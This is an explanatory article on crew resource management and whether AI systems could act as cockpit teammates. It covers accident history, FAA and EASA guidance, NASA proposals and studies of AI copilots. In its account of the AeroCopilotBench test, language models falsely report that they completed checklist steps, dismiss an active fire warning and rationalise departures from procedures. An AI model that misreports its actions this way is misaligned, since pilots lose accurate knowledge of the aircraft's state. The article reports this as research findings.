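# Can AI take part in crew resource management? Dividing flight duties and authority between pilots and automation

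## What is crew resource management, and how does it treat automation today?

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training and procedures that airlines use to make pilots work as a team. It teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Crews learn how to share out the work, tell a captain that something is wrong, check one another's actions and make decisions when time is short. Pilots learn to handle the aircraft in separate training. CRM began in the United States around 1980 and had spread to airlines worldwide by the 1990s. Regulators in the United States and Europe now require airline pilots to train in it.

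CRM was designed for human crews. Since then, the cockpit crew of a large airliner has shrunk from three to two, software has taken over more of the work, and NASA researchers have proposed extending CRM to automated teammates. Whether an AI system could be such a teammate depends on what CRM requires of crew members, and most of those requirements stem from accidents in the 1970s.

### Two accidents and a simulator study

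On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a Douglas DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon. As the landing gear came down, the crew heard a thump and felt the aircraft shake and yaw, and the green light that confirms the gear is locked did not come on. The captain, Malburn McBroom, broke off the approach. For about an hour the aircraft circled southeast of the city while the crew looked for the fault and prepared for an emergency landing. The gear was down and locked, but a corroded part had let one leg fall too fast, and the jolt had broken the switch that operated the light.

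The DC-8 had left Denver with 46,700 pounds of fuel for a trip that required 31,900. It used up the margin by circling for an hour with the landing gear down and the flaps partly extended. The first officer and the flight engineer (who managed the aircraft's systems) both mentioned the fuel to the captain, but neither told him plainly that the engines were about to stop. The aircraft crashed in a suburb six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed the crash to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to what his colleagues told him. It added that the other two had either not grasped how serious the situation was or failed to communicate their concern.

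Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 had crashed six years earlier, on December 29, 1972, and there too the trouble began with a landing gear light. The crew of the Lockheed TriStar, approaching Miami at night, set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet over the Everglades while they dealt with the light, whose bulbs had burnt out. The autopilot stopped holding the altitude, probably because one of the pilots had leaned on the control column, and the aircraft began a descent too gentle to feel. A chime at the flight engineer's station signalled the departure from 2,000 feet, but the engineer had gone below to look at the gear and neither pilot reacted. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude. The crew answered that they wanted to turn back towards the airport. The crash killed 101 people. The instruments the pilots needed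 were all working, but each pilot had left the flying to the autopilot and nobody was assigned to monitor it.

Alan Diehl, an aviation psychologist who investigated Flight 173 for the NTSB, noticed that the two crashes resembled each other and the 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife. He drafted a recommendation that airlines teach "flight deck resource management", with participative management for captains and assertiveness for everyone else in the cockpit.

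NASA already had similar evidence from *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions* (1979), in which the British physician and pilot H. P. Ruffell Smith had qualified airline crews fly a complete trip in a Boeing 747 simulator. The crews first flew a short, easy leg from Washington to New York. They then set off for London and had to deal with an engine shutdown, a hydraulic failure, poor weather, and a choice of where to land. Observers logged the errors while instruments recorded the flight and the pilots' heart rates. The number of errors varied widely between crews, and the average rose with workload, but this rise was unrelated to the rise in heart rate. Crews also varied in how long they took to make decisions, and Ruffell Smith linked the differences to how well each captain managed the resources on the flight deck.

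The study was small and observational, so it could not prove that better management would reduce errors. But every crew was qualified on the aircraft and faced the same flight, so a lack of technical training probably did not explain the differences in their errors.

### From seminars to observable skills

NASA held a workshop for airlines and government experts in 1979, and United started the first comprehensive airline programme in 1981. Early courses resembled the management seminars of the day, covering personality, individual psychology and leadership style, and pilots could complete them without any cockpit practice. Later courses focused on the crew as a group, and then on specific procedures.

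The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued its first circular on the subject, *Cockpit Resource Management Training*, in 1989. By the time of *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), "crew" had replaced "cockpit" because flight attendants, mechanics and others had joined the training. The 2004 circular also has a long appendix of behavioural markers, which describe conduct that an instructor can observe and discuss. One is that crew members "speak up and state their information with appropriate persistence" until the matter is clearly resolved. An instructor who had watched the crew of Flight 173 in a simulator could have pointed to the minute when that failed to happen, which would have been much more useful than a remark about the first officer's personality.

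Pilots practise crew resource management mainly in line-oriented flight training. A full crew, in their normal seats, flies a realistic airline trip in a simulator, deals with problems along the way, and then reviews the flight with an instructor. The method resembles Ruffell Smith's experiment, but its purpose is training. The FAA recommends using video in the review and suggests that airlines erase the tapes afterwards so that pilots will be candid.

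According to the FAA, measurements by the agency and NASA found better attitudes to teamwork after a first CRM course. They also found significant changes in how crews performed, both in the simulator and on real flights, where the airline kept up the practice. Without that reinforcement, attitudes tended to slide back. These findings make it plausible that CRM prevents accidents, but they do not measure how many.

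The most recent large change in crew resource management was threat and error management, which assumes that every flight involves both threats and errors, rather than treating error as something good crews avoid. A threat comes from outside the crew, like a thunderstorm, a late change of runway or a failed gear light. An error is the crew's own, such as typing a wrong altitude into a computer. The crew's task is to anticipate threats, catch errors and recover before the aircraft is in danger. *Annex II to ED Decision 2015/022/R* (2015), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes threat and error management among the general principles that every airline pilot should learn. This approach matters for the design of a cockpit team because a second crew member is useful largely for catching what the first one missed.

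### Who does what in the cockpit

At any moment, one of a modern airliner's two pilots is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, cross-checks the other pilot's actions, and handles most other tasks, such as the radio. These roles don't depend on rank. The captain is normally the pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight and has the final say, but may well be monitoring while the first officer flies.

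Pilots used to call the monitoring role "pilot not flying". The FAA began pressing for "pilot monitoring" in 2003 so that the name would describe what the pilot does, according to an advisory committee in the FAA's *ACT ARC Reco 16 4*. The committee cites the crashes of Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as cases where monitoring broke down.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) holds both pilots responsible for the flight path at all times and counts the pilot flying as flying the aircraft even when the autopilot is engaged. When the pilots swap roles, one assigns control aloud and the other accepts it aloud. Airlines should also tell the pilot monitoring when to step in, for instance after challenging the other pilot twice without getting a correction.

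Crews rely on standard operating procedures, which are written and tested sequences of actions that all of an airline's pilots use. These let two pilots who met an hour ago predict what the other will do. But a bad procedure can do harm. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. The announcement occupied one pilot just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies tend to arrive, and the airline eventually dropped the requirement.

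A widely used procedure for dealing with automation is "verbalize, verify, monitor". Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, presents it as a policy for both pilots. Suppose a controller clears an Airbus to descend to 8,000 feet. The pilot flying sets the new altitude, starts the descent and reads aloud the automation modes shown in a strip at the top of the main display, "Thrust idle, open descent, eight thousand." The pilot monitoring confirms that the other display shows the same modes and answers, "Checked." Both then watch to see that the nose drops, the altitude decreases and the aircraft levels off at 8,000 feet. If the strip had shown a different mode, the pilot monitoring would have answered with a correction, and the error would have lasted only a few seconds.

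Both Airbus and Boeing recommend calling out mode changes as good CRM technique, according to the FAA's *ACT ARC Reco 16 3*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Standard Calls* (2000) warns that if an expected call does not come, something may have failed or the other pilot may be incapacitated. Some airlines have found that crews call out every change reliably until they get busy, and then stop, so the FAA also describes a lighter scheme in which pilots announce only the changes that they did not expect or that come at a critical moment.

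Unnoticed errors help explain why regulators care about such a small ritual. The FAA cites a sampling of reports by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which pilots had not noticed 44% of the errors in entering data or using automated systems. The reports are not a random sample of flights, so the figure doesn't measure how often errors go unnoticed in ordinary flying, but it suggests that pilots often miss these errors when they make them.

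### Autopilots, flight management systems and machine learning

An autopilot steers the aircraft towards targets set by the pilots or another computer. Suppose the target is 8,000 feet and the aircraft is at 8,200. The autopilot measures the 200-foot difference, calculates how far to lower the nose, moves the control surfaces, and measures again, repeating the cycle many times a second until the difference is gone. Its mode determines which quantity it controls, such as altitude, rate of descent, heading, or alignment with a radio beam to the runway. Engineers wrote the rules for these calculations in advance, including the rules for when one mode replaces another.

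A flight management system works a level above the autopilot. Before departure, the pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the winds. The system combines these with a database of airways and airports and with aircraft performance data to compute a flight path, which it can pass to the autopilot as a series of targets. It may also manage thrust and track fuel flow. If a pilot enters the wrong waypoint, the system can do all this correctly and still send the aircraft to the wrong place.

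A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers have written down. Engineers choose a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, often millions or more, and run it on examples such as photographs of runways with the runway marked. A training procedure compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this until the model performs well on new examples. The model could then find a runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Other models, trained on text, can summarise a weather report or answer a question about a checklist.

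In a cockpit, the important difference between an autopilot and a trained model is that the autopilot follows rules, while the model's behaviour is learned from examples. Autopilots surprise pilots fairly often, but an engineer can trace the surprise to a rule and put it in the manual. With a trained model, there may be no such rule to find. It can give a wrong answer with nothing broken, only because the situation differs from its examples in a way nobody thought of, so its makers must establish by testing where it is reliable. The model need not keep learning in flight, because engineers can freeze it after training. The Flight Safety Foundation teaches that a pilot should always be able to answer three questions about the automation: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing it, and what have I planned for it to do next? A pilot who knows the modes can answer all three for an autopilot.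 When a model gives advice, the pilot also needs to know whether the advice is good, which the three questions do not cover.

### Where the rules put automation

The definitions of CRM offer a starting point for arguing that it already has a role for machines. The FAA defines CRM as the effective use of "human resources, hardware, and information". EASA's examples of the available resources are "crew members, aircraft systems, supporting facilities and persons". On that wording, an autopilot and a first officer are both resources.

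The FAA's guidance on CRM treats automation as something the crew has to deal with, rather than as a participant. Besides the cockpit crew, the participants it names are dispatchers, flight attendants, maintenance staff and air traffic controllers, who are all people. Automation does appear in the behavioural markers, but none of them describes anything it should do for the crew. Under the markers, the captain's briefing should settle when to switch systems off, which entries the pilots must say aloud, and what each pilot's duties are towards the automation. Pilots should question how the automation is set up and leave enough time to program it before a manoeuvre. If programming it could overload them or make them lose track of the situation, they should use less automation.

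That circular is old, but the FAA still listed it as active in April 2026. In its newer, blunter guidance on flying with automation, the agency calls both manual flying and automated systems "tools" for managing the flight path. It warns airlines against policies that cover only how to use the automation, because these can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the machine, "whereas it should remain with the pilots at all times". The 2004 markers still referred to higher and lower levels of automation, but the FAA has since grown wary of those terms because pilots switch systems on and off independently, and the combinations do not fit a simple ranking.

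EASA's 2015 text is an "acceptable means of compliance", a way of satisfying the binding European rule on CRM training (ORO.FC.115). Like the FAA's circulars, the text is advisory. In it, EASA asks airlines to train pilots in the limits of automation and in their own limits when they use it, with special attention to losing track of which mode the automation is in, to surprises, and to complacency. EASA also notes that automation makes it more important for a crew to share an understanding of how the system performs. The UK Civil Aviation Authority uses the same wording on automation.

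EASA's syllabus emphasizes automation. Apart from case studies, it is the only subject that pilots should cover in depth in recurrent training; leadership, communication and fatigue are covered in less depth. The syllabus table lists automation as knowledge for the flight crew, next to monitoring and intervention. But it lists communication, cooperation and shared situational awareness under a separate heading for the whole aircraft crew, which includes pilots, cabin crew and anyone else working on board.

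Single-pilot flights are a good test of whether CRM treats automation as a colleague, since nothing else in the cockpit could count as one. EASA still calls for CRM training for these flights. The subjects it names include workload, decisions, surprise, and communication with other operational personnel and ground services, but not communication with the aircraft.

Both regulators treat automation as a resource for the crew to manage, not as a member of the crew. The training texts of 2004, 2015 and 2022 cover conventional automation and make people responsible for all the teamwork. A first officer who notices that fuel is running low and says nothing has failed to meet a written CRM standard, but no such standard is breached when an autopilot fails to hold its altitude. The pilots are expected to monitor it, though its designers may have breached the separate rules for certifying equipment.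 EASA has since made separate proposals for AI, which include a category for cooperation between people and machines.

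## What would an AI have to do to work by the rules of crew resource management?

Someone would first have to write CRM rules for machines. Shively, Lachter and two colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University, made an early attempt in their 2018 paper *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. They considered what each of the skills that airlines teach pilots would mean for a machine.

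The paper is about human-autonomy teaming, NASA's older term for human-AI teaming, in which people and an AI-based system share tasks and adjust to each other. It argues that automation is now more than a tool, because it can suggest courses of action and monitor both the pilots and the surroundings, but that it still fails outside the conditions its designers had in mind. It compares this to airline crews before CRM, whose members had individual skills but did not work well as a team. The paper lists things a machine might need to do to be a good teammate. It is a design argument and reports no experiment, so it leaves open whether crews with such a machine would fly more safely. The list is useful whether or not "teammate" is the right word, which is also disputed.

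### Two-way communication and working agreements

Pilots set targets for conventional automation, and it displays modes and alerts. Under two-way communication, as Shively and colleagues use the term, either side could also ask a question, suggest an explanation or add a fact the other lacks. A pilot may know something that no onboard sensor or database contains. The machine may detect a small drift in the fuel figures, and it should be able to show how confident it is that there is a leak, and why, so that the pilot can judge how far to rely on the warning.

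Their other mechanism, the working agreement, is like a standard operating procedure for a mixed crew. It sets out a goal, the steps towards it, and whether the automation or a particular human is responsible for each step. The airline or the crew settles this in advance so that nobody has to negotiate it in an emergency. Responsibility can depend on conditions. For example, the automation might have authority to follow a route by itself, but have to alert the pilot and ask whether to continue if it detects a possible hazard.

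An autopilot's altitude-hold mode resembles a very small working agreement in which the machine holds the altitude and the pilots watch. The agreement is a poor one if it doesn't cover what happens when the autopilot stops holding altitude. On Eastern 401, a chime sounded at an empty seat, and nothing in the system required anyone to answer it. An agreement that covered this could have required the system to repeat the alert to both pilots until one of them acknowledged it.

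Each of the two mechanisms depends on the other. If a condition in the agreement is met without the pilots knowing, the machine changes its behavior for no visible reason. CRM courses now warn pilots about this kind of surprise.

### The nine skills

The table lists the nine CRM skills in the proposal. Shively and colleagues discuss the gaps in current automation mainly under decision making. The other entries in the last column follow from how ordinary autopilots, flight management systems and cockpit alerts work.

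| Skill | What a human crew member does | What a machine would need | What systems in service mostly lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Passes on what matters and checks that it arrived | A channel in both directions, and a way to tell whether the pilot took the message in | Any means for the pilot to explain a situation |
| Briefing | Shares the plan, the alternatives and any worries | An interface for whatever the flight plan leaves out | The crew's concerns and intentions |
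| Backup | Takes over work from an overloaded colleague | Agreed rules for moving tasks, and a signal that workload is high | A measure of how busy the pilots are |
| Mutual monitoring | Watches a partner's actions and condition, and accepts correction | Data on what the pilots are doing, and displays that open its own workings to them | A picture of the crew's plan, and reasons the crew can inspect |
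| Leadership | Directs the others, or follows actively | A captain trained in its limits, and a memory of how that captain likes to work | Any adjustment to the person in charge |
| Decision making | Offers options and weighs those of others | The ability to evaluate a pilot's idea, justify its own and compare the two | Typically all three |
| Assertiveness | Presses a concern but yields to a better argument | Conditions for raising an alert, and several ways to get attention | A way to take in the pilot's counter-argument |
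| Adaptability | Drops a plan that no longer works | Continuous checking of the plan, with a threshold for proposing changes | A sense of which changes are worth a pilot's attention |
| Shared situation awareness | Keeps everyone's picture of the flight the same | An exchange of what each side knows, and a new briefing when the pictures diverge | A check on what the pilots believe |

The proposal is most concrete about decision making. Shively and colleagues suggest a "scratch pad" on which a pilot enters a possible course of action, such as a new route, and the system returns the predicted fuel, arrival time and risk. When the system makes a suggestion, it should supply the same figures and list the options it rejected. Flight management systems can already calculate fuel and arrival time for a route, but the proposal adds a side-by-side comparison of the pilot's and the system's suggestions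 on the same measures.

Assertiveness looks easy for a machine because it doesn't fear the captain, but the captain may still not listen. A human colleague can change tone, use a standard phrase or touch the captain's shoulder. Shively and colleagues ask what a machine's equivalent of that touch would be, but do not have an answer. They suggest that a working agreement specify when the system must alert the pilots. A system that yields to a better argument is harder to build. A pilot can silence an alert, but that gives the system no information about whether the pilot had a good reason or just wanted quiet.

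Backup behaviour is awkward to automate because arranging the help can add to the pilot's workload. In a human crew, a captain who needs to run a checklist and plan a diversion might give the first officer both the flying and the radio. To offer similar relief, a machine needs some signal that the pilot is overloaded. It could infer this from sensors, but then it might take over a task without the pilot noticing, and announcing the change would add to the load. Alternatively, the pilot could hand over the task by voice or with a button, which keeps it clear who is doing what but requires an action at the busiest moment. The researchers leave the choice to further work.

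The system and the pilots would also have to monitor each other. The system would check whether the pilots are doing their tasks on time and planning far enough ahead. The pilots would need to see why it recommends an airport and have some indication that it is still working properly. Shively and colleagues also suggest that a system might alert controllers, or even take control, if a pilot were incapacitated or hostile, though that is more a question of authority than of teamwork.

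A computer may have an advantage in adaptability. People tend to stick with a plan because they have already invested in it, whereas a computer can compare the plan with alternatives every few seconds. But it could then propose a new route every time the wind shifts. A working agreement could restrict it to proposals that cut time or risk by more than a set amount, or allow it to make small corrections by itself.

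The remaining skills depend on information that is difficult to put into a machine. The route is already in digital form before a briefing, but a captain's unease about a line of storms is not. Briefings also let strangers assess each other, and Shively and colleagues imagine a profile of each pilot's preferences that would follow the pilot from cockpit to cockpit. In flight, one pilot may hear a controller say 27,000 feet while the other hears 26,000. The gap in understanding between a machine and a pilot is wider, because the machine receives far more sensor data and the pilot understands far more about people. The researchers would let either side call for a new briefing when the other's actions no longer make sense. They would keep the pilot in command throughout, and they see no change in that for the foreseeable future.

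### An example: diverting for a sick passenger

Shively and colleagues mention medical diversions only briefly, as a case where the pilot may know more than the automation about the hospitals near an airport. The working agreement below is an example based on that remark, and its rules and figures are invented.

An airliner is cruising, with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring, when the cabin crew report that a passenger has slurred speech and a weak arm. The captain selects "medical diversion", which starts the agreement. The system cannot start it alone because it cannot detect that anyone is ill. The first officer keeps flying and now also handles the radio, so the captain can talk to the cabin crew and a doctor on the ground. The system collects weather, runway and fuel data and proposes airports.

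The AI removes any airport with a runway that is too short or weather below the limits, then ranks the rest by time to landing. The flight could land at Airport A in 22 minutes and at Airport B in 31. The display shows the reasons for this order and a note that the ranking does not include the drive to a hospital.

The doctor suspects a stroke and tells the captain that the only suitable hospital in the region is 15 minutes by ambulance from Airport B and 50 from Airport A. The system lacks this information, so the captain enters the two driving times, and the system returns total times to treatment of 72 minutes through A and 46 through B. The captain chooses B. The system drafts the new route, and the first officer reads it aloud. The first officer activates it only after the captain confirms it, and both pilots watch the aircraft turn.

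The agreement also specifies when the system must interrupt the pilots:

- The expected time to treatment rises by more than ten minutes.
- Another airport becomes the quicker choice.
- The weather at B falls below the limits.
- The forecast fuel at landing drops below the required reserve.

The AI stays quiet about a one-minute change caused by the wind. If nobody acknowledges an alert, it repeats the alert by voice to both pilots but does not change the route.

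Ten minutes later, 36 minutes remain to treatment through B. Then a thunderstorm reaches the airport, and the system forecasts a 40-minute delay. It alerts the pilots that treatment is now 76 minutes away through B and 74 through A, which is 24 minutes' flying away. The first officer asks the controller, who expects to hold them for only ten minutes. The captain enters that delay, which brings the total through B down to 46 minutes, and keeps the plan. Under the agreement, this answer closes the alert, but the system must alert the pilots again if the hold lasts longer than ten minutes. Without such a rule, it might stop alerting the pilots after being overruled once, or repeat the same warning every minute until they switch it off.

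Most of this needs no machine learning. Conventional software could rank the airports and track the thresholds if the pilots had a quick way to enter what they know. The thresholds are the weak point, because ten minutes may be reasonable for a stroke but much too long for a passenger whose heart has stopped, and no one can write a separate agreement for every illness.

### Two CRM rules in software

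Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, programmed two of the rules of CRM into a software copilot for a simulated air taxi, the AgustaWestland AW609 tiltrotor. The first rule is that the copilot waits for an acknowledgement after it tells the pilot something. The second is that the human, as pilot in command, listens to the copilot's input but makes the final decision.

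The copilot ran on Soar, a framework for building AI systems out of if-then rules. Soar can support learning, but this version of the copilot did not learn, so engineers could read every rule that governed it.

In one of the two emergencies, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The aircraft also estimates its position with a laser-based sensor (lidar) and, separately, with an inertial unit that tracks the aircraft's motion. The software counts a sensor as reliable if its position estimate is within a set horizontal and vertical distance of at least one other sensor's, so either at least two sensors are reliable or none are. When the GPS estimate drifts away from the other two, the copilot warns the pilot and gives the corrected position, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

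In the other emergency, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot brings up a checklist, reminds the pilot about the GPS, presents the best alternative site, and explains the choice. The pilot can accept the site or ask for others. In each emergency, a different member of the team notices the problem first.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then used formal verification, mathematical proof that a model of a system has a given property. They listed their requirements for the copilot and their expectations of the pilot, and proved that a team meeting both would behave in certain ways. For example, if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it. An unreliable sensor is in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just failed, or no reliable one was available a moment earlier.

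These proofs assume that the copilot meets its requirements, so the researchers checked this separately. They translated the Soar rules into the language of a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach and either confirms a property or finds a sequence of steps that violates it. They ran 24 queries for the GPS emergency and 26 for the aborted landing.

The work exposed nine errors, including five in the copilot's design. One of those five made the copilot miss the pilot's answer to the sensor warning, which another part of the software was handling, and another made it miss the pilot's choice after the aborted landing. The copilot also failed to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. These would be CRM problems in a human crew member, but here they came from a few faulty rules that engineers could find.

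The proofs establish who decides, but not whether the decision is good. If a pilot wrongly insists that the GPS is fine, the verified rule guarantees that the aircraft keeps using it. The copilot later issues a reminder, but this is much less persistence than is expected of a first officer under the FAA's behavioural markers.

More seriously, the proofs assume that the pilot responds to every sensor warning. The researchers left pilots who answer late or not at all to future work, along with hardware failures and copilots that learn. A crew would most need help in those cases. The requirements also matched the code only loosely in places, because the team had developed them in parallel. For instance, the requirements referred to a "recommended sensor", a concept missing from the copilot.

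Bhattacharyya and colleagues justify using CRM partly by citing a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM rules. In that survey, reported in Taylor's *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model* (2019), 53 of 77 airline pilots agreed, 20 neither agreed nor disagreed, and four disagreed. Taylor recruited the pilots online, mostly through LinkedIn, and asked about the automation they already flew with, so the result is weak evidence about what pilots want from AI. In the same survey, 75 of the 77 said that they always follow CRM rules themselves, which seems slightly exaggerated.

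### Common ground and predictability

Working together takes more than waiting for an acknowledgement. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) had already set a harder test, with four requirements based on how people coordinate in general. The participants must agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and repair misunderstandings, an agreement called the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect one another. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that allow a short message to make sense.

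The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine should:

1. enter into the compact, and signal when it cannot keep its part;
2. model what its partners are doing and whether they are in trouble;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret its partners' signals;
7. negotiate goals;
8. plan in collaboration, treating plans as open to change;
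9. help direct attention to what matters;
10. keep down the cost of coordinating.

The earlier paper *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named two essentials. People should be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they should be able to redirect it easily. Most of the NASA proposal serves those two ends. The 2004 list also requires the machine to understand certain things about the people.

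Common ground is the most difficult of these. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he telephoned to make sure. Similarly, a cockpit system that has displayed a warning cannot assume that the pilot has noticed it. Even a pilot who acknowledges the warning, by pressing a button or saying a word, may not have understood it.

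Automation can also erode common ground by handling a problem so well that the crew don't notice it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without any outward sign. The crew remain unaware until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues want automation to signal that it is having trouble before it fails, as a colleague would. Designers usually set an alarm to go off at a fixed threshold, but an alarm that ignores context tends to go off too early or too late. The ten-minute rule in the medical diversion has this problem.

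In their NASA proposal, Shively and colleagues would like automation to adapt to each pilot's style, as a good first officer does. But Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts, the harder it becomes to predict, and that people may then be reluctant to adapt to it. A system that has adapted to one pilot loses the advantage of a standard procedure, because the next pilot may not know what to expect from it. A sensible compromise would let the system adapt its wording and the timing of minor messages but keep its duties and its conditions for acting the same for everyone.

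Even conventional automation, which does not adapt in this way, is less predictable than pilots think. In Taylor's survey, 69 of the 77 pilots said they could easily predict what the automation would do, but 29 said its actions sometimes surprised them, so at least 21 gave both answers.

Coordination also takes time and attention. If an AI required a spoken answer to every message, busy crews would probably stop answering, just as they skip routine mode callouts. Its designers would have to decide which messages should require an answer.

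Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. But they expected limited versions, in which a machine might take part as a novice or a young child does, taking language literally and grasping little nuance.

### What language models change

Language models have made part of that forecast out of date. A pilot can now state a concern in ordinary words and receive an answer that takes it into account, without a special interface for entering hospitals or thunderstorms. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents an adviser of this kind for the X-Plane flight simulator. The system gives a language model live flight data and weather reports, retrieves relevant passages from the aircraft's manuals, and displays recommendations in a window, leaving authority with the pilot. This demonstration shows that engineers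 can connect these parts, but it does not measure how often the advice is right.

A language model should help most with three of the nine skills: communication, briefing and decision making. It can generate questions about a captain's concerns, summarise the answers, and explain why one airport ranks above another. Fluent language helps less with the other skills unless the model also behaves consistently.

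In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 12 language models in the role of pilot monitoring. A written instruction at the start of each task stands in for the human pilot flying. The model then reads instruments and operates switches in a simulated cockpit to deal with an emergency such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. The 73 tasks are based on the official handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. To succeed, a model must reach every goal in the procedure without breaking a safety rule. A model that breaks one fails the task, even if it later puts the switch back.

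The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. Each model attempted each task three times, and the best one succeeded all three times on 53.4% of the tasks. In about two-thirds of failed runs, the models achieved the critical results, such as restarting the engine, but did not complete another required step.

The inconsistency is more worrying for teamwork than the average score. In 30.6% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some of its three attempts and failed on others. Models often left out a step that they had carried out in another attempt at the same task. A pilot working with such a system could not learn which steps to check, because the omissions would change from one attempt to the next. The system therefore does not meet Klein and colleagues' requirement of mutual predictability, even though it can sometimes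 complete the procedure correctly.

Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs by four of the models, not including the best one. Some failures amounted to a loss of common ground. One model read an active electrical fire warning and dismissed it as "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning a leftover indication of a fire already out. In other runs, a model reported at the end that it had completed a step it had not carried out. A pilot who believed that report would be misinformed about the state of the aircraft by the crew member responsible for keeping the pilot informed.

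In 39.1% of these failures, the model gave a plausible reason for departing from the handbook, a pattern that may be harder to remove. For example, one model left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power, reasoning that switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. Several models made the same kinds of argument, mostly in four of the 12 emergency scenarios. On tasks from those four, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 80% on other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. General knowledge seems to be of limited help when a particular aircraft's procedures differ from the usual ones. A plausible explanation also makes the error harder for a tired pilot to reject.

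These results do not show how a finished cockpit product would perform. The models could not see or look up the emergency procedures, whereas a real pilot would have a checklist. They would probably make fewer mistakes with the handbook, and newer models may do better even without it. The test had no human pilots for comparison, and a light aircraft is much simpler than an airliner. Still, the test revealed inconsistency that a score on an aviation knowledge test would not have shown.

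A better language model could not meet some of these demands by itself. A model that relies on words cannot tell that a pilot is overloaded if the pilot is too busy to speak. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) addresses this by using sensors to measure the pilot's mental state and adjusting a language model's guidance accordingly. Its developers tried it with eight pilots doing pre-flight tasks in virtual reality. It remains unclear how the pilot would know that the system has reacted to the measurements. The model's authority also has to come from the airline and the regulator, who must decide whether it may change a route, however good the reasons for the change.

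The AI systems that converse best are also the hardest to verify. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could prove things about their copilot because its behaviour consisted of rules that they could translate, but a language model has no such list of rules. One possible solution is for the language model to handle the conversation while conventional software holds the working agreement, tracks the checklist and determines when an alert is due. A model that missed a step then could not mark it as done. Klein and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call policies. These are explicit limits that people can impose on a machine from outside, without rewriting it or relying on its cooperation.

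This division would still leave assertiveness largely to the model, because the software could force an alert but not judge the captain's reply. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the pilot flying never speaks again after the opening instruction, so we can't learn from the results whether a model would hold to a correct warning when a captain dismissed it, or drop a mistaken one when the captain explained the mistake.

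## How are flight duties divided between pilots and machines?

Engineers call deciding which tasks people do and which machines do "function allocation". In the working agreement for the medical diversion, for example, the system ranked the airports and the captain chose one. Researchers have been looking for a general method of making these decisions since 1951, and most later methods try to fix a fault in an earlier one.

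### Fitts's list

The oldest method comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report on American air traffic control by a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

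Designers concluded from the list that each task should go to whichever side does it better. By that rule, an autopilot should hold the altitude and a captain should decide whether to divert, which is roughly how airliners work. Such comparisons later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Newer versions replace "men" with "humans", making it HABA-MABA.

Parts of the list are out of date, since a trained model can now recognise a runway in a camera image. A more lasting fault is that the list covers doing tasks but not checking them. According to the list, the autopilot was the right choice for holding 2,000 feet on Eastern 401, but no entry covered who should notice when it stopped holding that altitude.

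### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), were concerned with remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. Sheridan later reworded the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and in that version the computer:

1. offers no help;
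2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out;
7. acts, and then always informs the person;
8. informs the person only if asked;
9. informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

For a busy cockpit, the most important step on this scale is from level 5 to level 6. If a distracted pilot does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

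The scale gives a whole system a single number, which leaves out a lot of detail. The low levels concern how many options the computer offers, and levels 7 to 9 concern how much it tells the person after acting. The number also provides little information about systems that gather or interpret information without proposing any action, such as a display that estimates where a storm is heading.

### Four stages

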